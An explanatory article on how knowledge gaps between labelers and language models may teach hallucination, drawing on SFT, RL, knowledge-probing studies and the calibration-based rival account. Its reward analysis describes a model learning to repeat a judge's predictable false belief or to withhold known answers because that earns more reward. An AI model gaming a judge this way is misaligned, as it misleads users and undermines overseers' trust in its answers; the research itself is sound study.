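# Knowledge gaps between labeler and trained model as a cause of hallucination

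## Labelers, models and what each of them knows

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact, such as a wrong birthplace or an invented spouse. One proposed cause is a knowledge gap between the model and the labeler used in its training. The labeler is the person, answer key or other model that supplies answers for the model to imitate or judges the answers it produces. The facts available to the labeler never quite match those the model has learned. According to the proposal, this gap can teach a model to make things up or to withhold facts it has learned.

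Such an effect is easiest to look for in closed-book questions, which are factual questions that the model must answer from what it has stored, with no text to consult. (A summary that contradicts its source article is also called a hallucination, but that is a different problem because the right answer was in the article.) *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) uses the closed-book question "What kind of work does Ron Konopka do?", for which the answer key has "geneticist". This question can serve as an example for every stage of training.

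### From raw text to answers

The model is first pretrained on an enormous body of text, where it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a pretraining stage of up to 5.9 trillion tokens for the fully open Olmo 3 models. If some of the pretraining text connects Konopka with genetics, the model may tend to continue "Ron Konopka was a" with "geneticist". Nobody enters such facts by hand or gets a list of which ones the model learned.

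A base model, meaning one that has only been pretrained, does not reliably answer questions. Given the question about Konopka, it might answer, but it might equally write more questions or remark that the question is important. *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) explains that all of these follow questions in ordinary text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows a real example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, gives Bush and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

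Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual next step. The labeler writes a demonstration, here the question followed by "geneticist", and training pushes the model to reproduce it. The probability that a model gives to an answer *a* after a question *q* is a product over the answer's tokens:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × P(a₃ | q, a₁, a₂) × …

SFT raises this product for the labeler's answer by the same procedure whether the model already leaned toward "geneticist" or had nothing stored about Konopka.

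In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes the answers instead of the labeler. It might answer "geneticist" on one attempt and "film director" on another, and a judge accepts, rejects or scores each one. Training then makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. According to Lambert, SFT adjusts the model token by token toward one specific response, while training on feedback scores the response as a whole and can also mark responses to avoid. But a judge can only assess answers the model produces, so it cannot reward "geneticist" if that answer never appears among the attempts.

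Real pipelines are more complicated than this. Ettinger and colleagues trained their reasoning model with SFT, then preference tuning (the model learns from pairs of responses, one better than the other), then RL on rewards that include automatic correctness checks. Some of their SFT demonstrations were synthetic, so the labeler was often not a person. Judges also vary. Some compare the model's answer with a correct one, while reference-free judges have no correct answer and must rely on their own knowledge.

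### A gap in either direction

Developers want the model to answer from its own knowledge, but, as Goldberg puts it, "we don't know what this internal knowledge contains." The labeler doesn't know either. A contractor with a search engine can write down thousands of facts that the model never absorbed. Without the search engine, the same contractor may well know less than the model when grading answers about Belizean towns or minor record labels.

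Goldberg describes a case where the gap runs both ways. Developers often take a freely available base model and train it to copy the answers of a stronger commercial model, which acts as the labeler. The two models probably hold different sets of facts, so the labeler is ahead on some questions and behind on others, and the training data doesn't mark which. The table sorts examples by the direction of the gap and the kind of signal. All of them except the copying case are invented.

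| | Demonstration | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Labeler knows more** | A contractor looks Konopka up and writes "geneticist"; the model has nothing stored about him. | An answer key rejects "film director"; the model has no better answer to offer. |
| **Labeler knows less** | A commercial model writes "I don't know" to a question that the base model copying it could have answered. | A reference-free judge who has never heard of Konopka rejects "geneticist". |

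Writing an answer and judging one also draw on different abilities, even within a single labeler. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes generation failures, such as answering "London" when asked for the capital of France, from verification failures, which are either false rejections (calling "Paris" wrong) or false acceptances (calling "London" right). The difficulty of judging depends on the wrong answers offered, since "Banana" is easier to reject than "London". Raw accuracy can also overstate a judge's ability. If nine in ten answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, so Davidson and colleagues subtract the score that accepting everything would earn.

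They then tested commercial models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on closing prices of S&P 500 shares, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor recognize the right figure when little had been written about an event, and could do both when a lot had been written. For events in between, they could recognize a figure that they could not reliably produce. A model may therefore be a better labeler when it judges answers than when it writes demonstrations, at least on moderately obscure facts.

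### Measuring what a model knows

Showing that a gap exists requires finding out what the model knows. Asking a question once and checking the answer is unreliable, because answers vary with the wording of the prompt and with chance. Gekhman and colleagues built SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), which asks each question many times. They used it on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, with questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset of questions made from entries in the Wikidata database, such as "Where was [person] born?"

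A base model may not answer a question given on its own, so they put four solved questions of the same type before the question, a format known as a 4-shot prompt. The question about Konopka follows questions about a film director, an actor, a philosopher and a politician, each with the occupation filled in. The choice of examples affects the result, so they draw ten random sets. For each of the ten prompts, the model gives one greedy answer, choosing the most likely token at every step (temperature T = 0), and 16 sampled answers, choosing tokens partly at random (T = 0.5). That makes 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question.

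They compute P_Correct(q, a; M, T), an estimate of how likely model M is to answer question q with the correct answer a at temperature T. At T = 0, it is the fraction of 10 greedy answers that are correct, and at T > 0, the fraction of 160 sampled answers that are correct. They use this estimate to define four categories.

| Category | Condition | Real question and answer | What the model produced |
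|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | P_Correct = 1 at T = 0 | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Ernest Holmes on every greedy try |
| MaybeKnown | P_Correct between 0 and 1 at T = 0 | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | Greedy: Belmopan under some prompts, Punta Gorda under others |
| WeaklyKnown | P_Correct = 0 at T = 0, above 0 at T > 0 | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | Greedy: film director, actor. Sampled: musician, journalist |
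| Unknown | P_Correct = 0 at every T | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas |

A question counts as Known if the model answers it correctly at least once in 170 attempts, on the reasoning that a model that is sometimes right must have some association with the fact. Even by this low standard, roughly a third of the questions were Unknown.

That share varies widely by subject. About 5% of the training questions of the form "Which country is [place] located in?" were Unknown, compared with about 53% for "Where was [person] born?" A labeler who copies answers from Wikidata therefore rarely gives this model a new fact about which country a place is in, but does so about half the time for birthplaces.

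The Benedict question shows a weakness in the scoring. SliCK counts an answer as correct only if it matches the key exactly, so "Minnesota", the state that Hubbard County is in, would have been marked wrong. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that did not match and found that 90 were wrong. The other ten were paraphrases or were more or less specific than the key. So some questions, though probably not many, are classed as Unknown only because the model's correct answers did not match the key.

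### Facts that never reach the output

A more serious limit is that a model can hold a fact it never produces. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such facts in three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model about 1,700 closed-book questions and sampled 1,000 answers per question. To measure knowledge, they paired every correct answer to a question with every wrong one and calculated the fraction of pairs in which a scoring method ranked the correct answer higher. External methods could use only the model's token probabilities, while internal methods could use its intermediate computations. Their internal method was a probe, a simple classifier trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. They say a model has hidden knowledge if the internal method ranks answers better than every external method.

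One of their questions is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine of the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Two correct candidates and four wrong ones make eight pairs to rank. Answer probability ranked three pairs correctly, asking the model whether each candidate was true ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. The answer in the key, "Volvo Buses", never came up in 1,000 samples.

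On average, the internal score outperformed the best external one by 40% in relative terms, though the gap varied widely between models (57% for Gemma, 14% for Llama). In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the answer in the key above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. Some of those top rankings could be luck, since the probe chooses from a finite list, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

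How much a model appears to know also depends on how it is asked. SliCK's prompts call for an immediate answer. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models whose step-by-step reasoning can be switched on and off. They found that switching it on brought out correct answers that up to 100 samples without it had missed, although the questions were mostly one-step facts with nothing to work out. Even filler text helped. Replacing Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, raised its accuracy on one set of questions from 20.6% to 26.2%.

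The newest measurements suggest that much stronger models also store many facts they fail to produce. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. They count it as known only if the model can answer four separate questions about it, two of them in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, as well as where Oasis played theirs). GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% without reasoning. The facts come from Wikipedia and are fairly prominent, so the encoded share would probably be lower for more obscure ones. The standard for knowing is also far stricter than SliCK's, so a fact could count as Known under one scheme but not the other.

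"Unknown" therefore describes what a model outputs under certain prompts. When a labeler demonstrates the answer to an Unknown question, the fact may be new to the model, or the model may have already stored it but be unable to retrieve it. SliCK cannot distinguish these cases, so it probably overstates how often the labeler knows something the model doesn't.

### One word for three kinds of error

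If a fine-tuned model said that Ron Konopka is a film director, researchers would call this a hallucination, but they could mean different things by the term.

The model may be guessing because it has no stored knowledge of the answer. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) call this HK− and assign the label when none of six attempts at a question contains the right answer. More prompting helps little here. The model needs an outside source, or it should abstain by saying "I don't know" or declining to answer.

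The model may instead have lost a fact that it used to produce. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) uses "hallucination" only for wrong answers to questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. It calls this loss factual forgetting and distinguishes it from gaps left by pretraining and from errors that arise only when the model answers.

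Errors of that last kind contradict knowledge the model can be shown to have. Simhi and colleagues call them HK+. Llama-3.1-8B answered that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt urged it to be factual and precise. On questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, this mild change of prompt produced wrong answers in roughly 4–12% of cases, and prompts containing false answers raised the rate to as much as 24%. The mild prompt also included one solved example instead of three, which may explain some of the errors. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) later split both HK− and HK+ errors by how certain the model was, and found that some models were highly certain of answers that contradicted their own knowledge.

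An ordinary accuracy score groups all of these together, and some careful definitions partly do too. Gekhman and colleagues count a fine-tuned model's wrong answer as a hallucination if the question was Known after pretraining. They acknowledge that this covers both cases where fine-tuning has erased the fact and cases where the fact is still there but the model says something else.

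## The argument that a knowledge gap teaches guessing or withholding

Three people set out the argument between 2021 and 2023, and all of them covered both directions of the gap. Leo Gao made the general case in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021), a short post about models that learn by copying human experts. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the idea to chatbots in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023, which The Decoder summarized. Goldberg wrote his essay the same month to spell out Schulman's reasoning. All three offered a mechanism but presented no experiment.

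In Gao's example, a human demonstrator who knows a lot about everyday matters rarely needs to ask about them. A model that copies the demonstrator will ask just as rarely, although it knows less and should ask more. If the demonstrator knows less than the model, the model copies questions it doesn't need to ask, then ignores the answers so that its decisions match the demonstrator's. A model answering closed-book questions has nobody to ask, and the nearest equivalent to asking is abstaining.

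Schulman described a pretrained model as holding a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it a procedure for reading answers off the graph. If a demonstration gives "Sci-Fi" as the genre of Star Wars, a fact already in the graph, the model learns only to answer correctly. But if a demonstration gives "Solo" as the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the film never came up in pretraining, the model learns to answer even when the fact is missing from the graph. This example is imperfect because the title can be guessed from the question. Conversely, Schulman said, training on wrong answers can teach a model to withhold information. He also expected small models trained on ChatGPT's output, as in the Alpaca project, to hallucinate more than before.

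Goldberg saw two possible results of training on a question like the one about "Solo". The model may memorize that one question and answer, which he considered harmless but not very useful, because the aim is to answer questions outside the training set. Or it may generalize and learn to make things up. Because labelers can't screen out such questions, he concluded that truthful answering requires RL.

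### Copying someone who has seen the answer

The mathematics is in a one-line footnote to Gao's post. Let *q* be a question, *x* an answer, and *h* whatever the labeler has seen that the model has not, such as a web page about Ron Konopka. Then

P(x | q) = Σₕ P(x | q, h) × P(h | q)

Here P(h | q) is the probability of each possible *h*, given only the information the model has, and P(x | q, h) is the probability that the labeler writes *x* after seeing *h*. SFT raises the average log-probability of the labeler's answers. For a model that can't see *h*, this average is highest when the model's distribution is P(x | q).

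Sampling from P(x | q) gives the same results as drawing an *h* at random from P(h | q), then writing what the labeler would write after seeing it. The best possible imitation therefore amounts to guessing what the labeler saw, then answering as confidently as someone who saw it.

Suppose the model knows only Konopka's name, and that among the people it can't tell apart from him, 30% are film directors, 20% are actors and 2% are geneticists. A labeler who looks each person up writes the occupation without hedging. A model that imitates the labeler as well as possible writes "film director" 30% of the time, also without hedging. The labeler never writes "I don't know", so every term in the sum for that answer is zero, and the model never writes it either.

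Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents had already encountered this problem. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* that a student copying a better-informed teacher learns the teacher's average behavior over all the situations that look alike to the student. In one of their examples, there are four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 to anyone who enters a fixed code. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give a penalty of 2, and only the teacher can tell them apart. The teacher always opens the door with the reward of 2, so a student who copies the teacher picks one of those three doors at random and loses 2/3 on average, when it could have worked out the code and received 1 every time. The demonstrations never show the coded door being used because the teacher doesn't need it. For the same reason,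 a set of answers that labelers looked up doesn't include "I don't know." *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) applies the point to exploration, which an expert with privileged information doesn't need to demonstrate.

The gap can also be in ability rather than factual knowledge. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano imagines a person who stacks blocks in three seconds and knocks over the pile 5% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks but can knock them over just as the person does. Anyone would want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but the person never does that, so by several natural measures of similarity the robot's closest imitation is to fail every time. Gao also extends his argument to mental arithmetic. A model that is worse at arithmetic than its demonstrator, but copies how often the demonstrator uses a calculator, will use one too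 rarely.

### A hundred questions

A calculation shows how strongly SFT favors guessing. Suppose the model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and can narrow each of the other 40 down to 20 candidates that seem equally likely. The labeler has looked up every answer, so "I don't know" never appears in the data. Assume for now that the model can't memorize the 40 answers.

Suppose that on each of the 40 unknown questions, the model puts probability *s* on "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly over the 20 candidates. Each of the labeler's answers then has probability (1 − s)/20, and the log-likelihood of all 40 is 40 × ln((1 − s)/20). Maximum likelihood means making this number as high as possible.

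| Probability of "I don't know" (s) | Probability of the labeler's answer | Log-likelihood of the 40 answers | Expected false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | −119.8 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | −147.6 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | −211.9 | 3.8 |

The likelihood is highest when the model never abstains. It then gives an average of 62 right answers, 60 from knowledge and 2 by luck, and 38 wrong ones. A model that answered only the 60 questions it knows would make no false statements, but it would give the labeler's answers to the other 40 a probability of zero, which is the worst possible fit to the data.

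The probabilities in the top row are well calibrated in the sense that the model gives each candidate 5% and each is right 5% of the time. The overconfidence is in the wording, because a user sees one sampled answer, "film director", in the same form as an answer the model was sure of. Gao complains that the method "fails silently" because the model fills in whatever is missing without indicating that it has done so.

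Recent work on self-distillation comes close to isolating the effect, although it deals with reasoning problems rather than recall. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student but has extra material in its prompt, such as a reference solution. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, describe such a teacher as "no stronger than the student, only better informed". *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that when a 1.7-billion-parameter student had gone wrong partway through a problem, the informed teacher recovered a correct answer 77% of the time, compared with 37% for the student. With an unrelated solution in its prompt, the teacher recovered only 32% of the time, so the advantage came from the solution's content.

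The same paper proves a version of Gao's identity for this setting. The student's best imitation is the teacher's behavior averaged over the solutions the teacher might have seen, and copying the teacher where its advantage is large can leave the student's probabilities more spread out. But *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that the more a teacher's prompt revealed, the less uncertainty the teacher expressed. Training that suppressed such expressions in the student improved results in chemistry and worsened them in mathematics. This combination of more spread-out probabilities and less hedging in the text also matches the prediction in the top row of the table.

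Real training may not even preserve the spread. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) reports that standard distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from a larger one, suppresses the variability of each student's output, while separately trained students still differ from one another. If closed-book answers follow this pattern, one copy of a model might answer "film director" for Konopka and another "actor", each with little uncertainty even in its token probabilities.

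Adding a few "I don't know" answers to the training data helps only a little. Suppose the labeler can't find the answer to 5 questions in every 100 and writes "I don't know" for those, and that these failures are unrelated to what the model knows. A model that imitates the labeler as closely as possible then abstains on 5% of all questions. It withholds 3 of the 60 answers it knows, abstains on only 2 of the 40 it doesn't know, and still makes about 36 false statements. Goldberg notes that a labeler could teach the model to refuse a whole class of questions, such as anything about people, but calls this a very weak proxy for abstaining when the model doesn't know the answer.

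The result depends on whether the labeler and the model are ignorant of the same things. If the labeler abstained on exactly the 40 questions that the model can't answer, imitation would give the ideal result. *RAIL* (2026), on training agents to copy better-informed teachers, states the general condition that, given the student's information, the teacher's extra information must not affect what the teacher does. Few labelers could meet this condition deliberately. The post *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* points out that someone writing ordinary demonstrations only has to find out what is true, while someone teaching a model to say "I don't know" must also find out what the model knows.

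### Building on a guess

A guess can also mislead the model about what comes next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of the expert's choices, but the records omit what the expert knew, so the model picks each box half the time. This is the same average over hidden information as in Gao's footnote, and so far the model has done as well as it can.

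In every record, the box that the expert opened held the prize. Once the model has opened box 1, it therefore predicts with certainty that the prize is there, although the chance is still one half. It predicts as if the expert had made the choice. In the notation of Ortega and colleagues, where θ is the location of the prize and *a* is the choice, the model computes P(θ | a). It should compute P(θ | do(a)), where "do" marks a choice made without knowledge of θ. Such a choice carries no information about the prize, so P(θ | do(a)) equals P(θ), which is one half.

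In a longer game, the error compounds. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one that paid out 75% of the time and four that paid out 25% of the time. The simulated expert knew the best machine and chose it 60% of the time. An imitator that treated its own past choices as the expert's settled mainly on a wrong machine in two of three twenty-round runs. With the correction, it ended on the best machine in all three runs. These few runs only illustrate the mathematical result, which doesn't depend on them.

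A language model is in the imitator's position whenever it continues its own text. If it has written that Konopka is a film director, it continues as though an informed author had written those words, and may well add a filmography. *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* argues that fine-tuning makes this worse by steering the model toward the kind of text that experts write. Physics professors almost never stop halfway through an article to admit a basic error, so a model that has learned to write like them will rarely do so either.

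Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when the text the model is given contains enough information about the hidden facts. The effect is also limited when the answer is one word long. When it does matter, more demonstrations of the same kind won't remove it. Their remedy needs an expert who responds to the model's own choices, and records of the expert's actions in other games don't include those responses.

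### A labeler who knows less

When a model knows more than the labeler, imitating the labeler as closely as possible means using the extra knowledge only to predict what the labeler would write. Suppose a labeler knows the capitals of seven in ten districts and writes "I don't know" for the rest, with no pattern the model can detect. A model that knows every capital will still abstain on three in ten. If the labeler instead writes down a mistaken belief, and the model can predict which one, the model learns to state it.

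In RL, nothing requires the model to match the labeler's wording, and the outcome depends on which response earns more. Let *p* be the probability that the model's answer is right, *a* the rate at which the judge accepts right answers, and *b* the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. An accepted answer earns 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" earns *r*. Answering pays more than abstaining when

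pa + (1 − p)b > r

For a perfect judge, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, which leaves p > r, a form of Chow's 1970 rule for when to decline to answer. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested this threshold in RL on several tasks, including grade-school mathematics with an option to abstain. The model got about 70% of the training problems right when it answered. It never ended up abstaining on nearly everything in runs where answering had the higher expected reward, based on its accuracy before RL. In some of their other tasks, runs that began slightly below the threshold also recovered, because practice raised the success rate in time. Practice probably helps less with closed-book questions, since it can't teach a model Konopka's occupation if the model never stored it.

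In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used this reward scale to train models on closed-book questions, with r = 0.5. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and the judge accepts 10% of wrong answers. If the judge accepts 95% of right answers, answering earns 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.865, compared with 0.5 for abstaining. If the judge accepts only 40% of right answers, answering earns 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.37, so the model does better by abstaining, even though it gives up 90 right answers in every 100 questions to avoid 10 wrong ones. The two choices earn the same when *a*, the share of right answers the judge accepts, is about 0.54. When *a* is below 0.5, even a model that is always right does better by abstaining, because answering earns it only *a*.

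So far the judge has only been too skeptical, but it may also hold a false belief. Suppose it accepts the answer it wrongly believes 80% of the time, and the model can predict that answer 80% of the time. When the model predicts wrongly, it gives some other wrong answer, which the judge accepts at the usual 10% rate. Giving the answer it thinks the judge believes then earns the model 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66.

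| Response | Judge accepts 95% of right answers | Judge accepts 40% of right answers | Judge accepts 40% and has a predictable false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 0.865 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| "I don't know" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The judge's false belief | – | – | 0.66 |
| What training favors | Answering | Withholding | Falsehood |

With these figures, repeating the judge's false belief has a higher expected reward than abstaining once the model can predict that belief about 57% of the time. Only this repetition is a hallucination, because the model states something untrue that its own knowledge contradicts. When the model withholds, it says nothing false, and the user only misses an answer that the model could have given.

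A credulous judge encourages falsehood in a simpler way. If *b* is above *r*, even a blind guess earns more reward than abstaining. Yue and Vance saw something like this when they used Qwen3.5-9B as a reference-free judge. At its default setting it accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models learned to answer everything. According to The Decoder, Schulman has a similar worry that human judges often lack the information to verify a claim and approve "what's convincing, what sounds right".

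Yue and Vance found evidence that a model can't easily predict a judge's false beliefs on new questions. They measured how often a judge accepted wrong answers from the model it had trained, and how often other judges accepted the same answers. The two rates differed by 34 percentage points on the training questions but only 3 on new ones. The models had memorized which wrong answers were rewarded on each training question. But the judges and the trained models were all fairly small, and a popular misconception should be easier to predict than one judge's stray mistake, because it will have appeared in the pretraining text.

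### Does training simply add the fact?

Readers objected in the comments under Goldberg's essay that if training on "Solo" updates all of the model's weights, it adds the fact to the graph, just as pretraining would have. The model would then answer the question correctly because it had learned the fact. On this view, Schulman's picture of a fixed graph fits only light fine-tuning that changes the last few layers.

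The objection is right about the question in the training set. SFT raises the probability of "Solo" there, and the model can store the fact. Goldberg allows for such memorization, though the worked example above assumed that it doesn't happen. But learning Konopka's occupation gives the model no information about anyone else's. If the training changes how it answers questions about other people, it must have learned something besides the fact. Gekhman and colleagues also found that models are slow to store facts this way.

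The people who wrote the pretraining text also knew things that the model didn't, so Gao's equation applies to their sentences as much as to a labeler's answers. A base model completing "Ron Konopka was a" already guesses what an informed author would write. Fine-tuning on demonstrations would then strengthen this tendency by making a short, definite answer the usual response to a question. Only experiments can show how much fine-tuning adds.

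### Why a guess on one question could affect others

Goldberg's more worrying possibility, that the model generalizes from its guesses, needs a reason why it would. Training changes weights that many questions share. Bottman and Oblomkov write this down for RL with two possible verdicts. Let xᵢ be the model's log-odds of giving one verdict over the other on question *i*, and let the gradient ∇xᵢ list how sensitive xᵢ is to each weight. To a first approximation, a training step on question *i* changes xⱼ, the log-odds on another question *j*, in proportion to

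⟨∇xᵢ, ∇xⱼ⟩

which is the inner product of the two gradients. It is large when the two verdicts depend on the same weights in the same way, and near zero when they depend on different ones.

This suggests that SFT on a fact about Konopka should make the model readier to answer questions about other people it doesn't know, while the fact itself should mostly stay tied to him. The choice between answering and abstaining probably depends on much the same weights for Konopka as for anyone else the model doesn't know, whereas the choice of "geneticist" over "film director" depends more on weights tied to his name. This is a conjecture about SFT, but Yue and Vance found a similar split in RL. Wrong answers that a judge accepted did not spread to other questions, as described above, but training with a judge that rewarded long answers led to longer answers on new questions in all eight runs.

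The argument also assumes that a model can tell, to some useful degree, when it doesn't know something. If it processes a question about a stranger differently from one about a celebrity, demonstrations can train it either to answer the question about the stranger anyway or to abstain. Without such a difference, no training could teach it to abstain on the right questions, so a knowledge gap could do little to make its abstention worse. Schulman thought that models could estimate whether they knew an answer, at least for simple questions. If so, the choice of unfamiliar examples in the training data is especially important, because it can affect whether the model learns to abstain on unfamiliar questions while still answering familiar ones.

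### Why a well-informed judge does less harm

The same gap has a different effect when the labeler judges answers instead of writing them. In the example of the 40 unknown questions, each with 20 equally likely candidates, a demonstrator who knows the answers teaches the model to guess. If a judge knows them, only one guess in twenty is accepted, so the model does better by abstaining, which scores 0.5, than by guessing, which scores 0.05 on average. The demonstrator supplies an answer that the model had no grounds to produce, whereas a judge who rejects "film director" doesn't supply a replacement.

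This protection depends on two things. The first is a reward for abstaining, because if *r* is 0, a guess worth 0.05 still beats "I don't know". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that RL that rewards correct outcomes but not abstention therefore selects against declining to answer across the whole training distribution.

The model must also sometimes say "I don't know" during training, or there is nothing to reward. Goldberg saw this problem, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) explains how it arises in common RL methods, which compare each response with the average for a group of attempts at the same question. If every attempt is an answer, a penalty for answering lowers each reward and the average by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the comparison. For example, if all eight attempts are wrong guesses, taking half a point from each still leaves them all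 equal to the average. Goldberg's workaround is to begin with some SFT on "I don't know" answers. Starting from ordinary demonstrations could make the problem worse. In the example of the four doors, Weihs and colleagues note that a student who has already copied the teacher can then find the code only by chance.

Little of a judge's knowledge reaches the model, because the judge can only choose among the model's own answers. When Yue and Vance trained models with an answer key, about 1.5 answers per hundred new questions changed from wrong to right, and 1.3 changed from right to wrong. They also trained models with no outside judge, rewarding each for the answer that most of its own earlier samples agreed on. Comparing the two, they estimate that a well-informed judge corrects about one extra answer in a hundred. The judge mainly taught the models to act on the confidence they already had.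 The models trained with the answer key were no better at deciding when to abstain than the untrained models could be by sampling 32 answers and abstaining where these disagreed most.

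## The rival view that pretraining and scoring cause hallucination without any gap

A base model makes things up before any labeler has written it a demonstration or graded its answers. The main rival to the knowledge-gap argument starts from this fact. On this view, pretraining produces a model that guesses, even if the training text contains no errors, and tests that mark answers only right or wrong then reward guessing. Adam Tauman Kalai and Santosh Vempala worked out the argument about pretraining in 2023 and added the one about tests with two colleagues in 2025.

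### Why good prediction leads to invention

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. A language model in a phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", because people often write sentences like this. But if the same model generates such sentences on its own, nearly all of them will be false, because it has no information about what most people ate last Tuesday.

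Kalai and Vempala call these arbitrary pieces of information factoids. They make the setting as favorable to the model as they can: every training document is true and contains at most one factoid, the world never changes, and nobody prompts the model. They also assume that false factoids far outnumber true ones and that the training data gives no reason to prefer one unseen factoid to another.

In this argument, a model is calibrated if the factoids it generates with a given probability occur in real text with that probability on average. New facts keep turning up in real text, so a calibrated model must assign some probability to factoids that weren't in its training data. The training data doesn't show which of those are true, so the model spreads the probability over all of them, and almost all are false.

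An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing gives the amount of probability involved. Take one statement out of the training data. If no other document repeats it, it would have been new to a model trained on the rest. The share of statements that appear exactly once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next statement will be new. With *n* training documents, Kalai and Vempala prove that, with at least 99% probability,

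hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true factoids / false factoids) − 7/√n

If half of all posts about lunch appear only once in the training data, about half of the lunches a calibrated model reports should be made up. This lower bound can't be much higher in general, because Kalai and Vempala also describe a calibrated model whose hallucination rate never exceeds the share of facts that appear once. That model memorizes every fact in its training data, including those that appear once, and errs only on facts absent from it. The facts that appear once are just used to estimate how many others are missing.

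Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found a roughly linear relationship between the monofact and hallucination rates in simulations. They also deliberately made models less calibrated by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which in some cases halved hallucination. The bound permits this because it includes a miscalibration term.

### From writing statements to classifying them

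Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a more general result that covers prompts and "I don't know" answers. They compare generating text with a yes-or-no task, where a classifier decides whether a statement is valid. Half of the test statements are valid, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are errors, drawn with equal probability from a set E of plausible errors. Any language model can serve as the classifier by accepting statements to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set, and rejecting the rest.

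Let err be the rate at which the model generates errors, err_iiv the rate at which it misclassifies test statements ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| the number of valid statements. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the shares differed, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions.

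The proof deals separately with the two mistakes a classifier can make. If the classifier accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. The error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears there.

Suppose the classifier rejects valid statements that make up a share *s* of real text, and so s/2 of the test. A calibrated model must put about the same share of its own output below the threshold. Nearly all of that output must be errors, because it can include at most |V| valid statements, each with a probability of no more than 1/|E|. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

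### A birthday with numbers

Suppose that someone asks a base model for the birthday of a person who never appears in its training data. There are 365 possible dates, of which one is valid and 364 are errors. (Leave out "I don't know" for the moment.) With nothing to go on, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date. It is right about the wrong dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date lies above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is then

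err ≥ 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 0.9973

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 0.9973.

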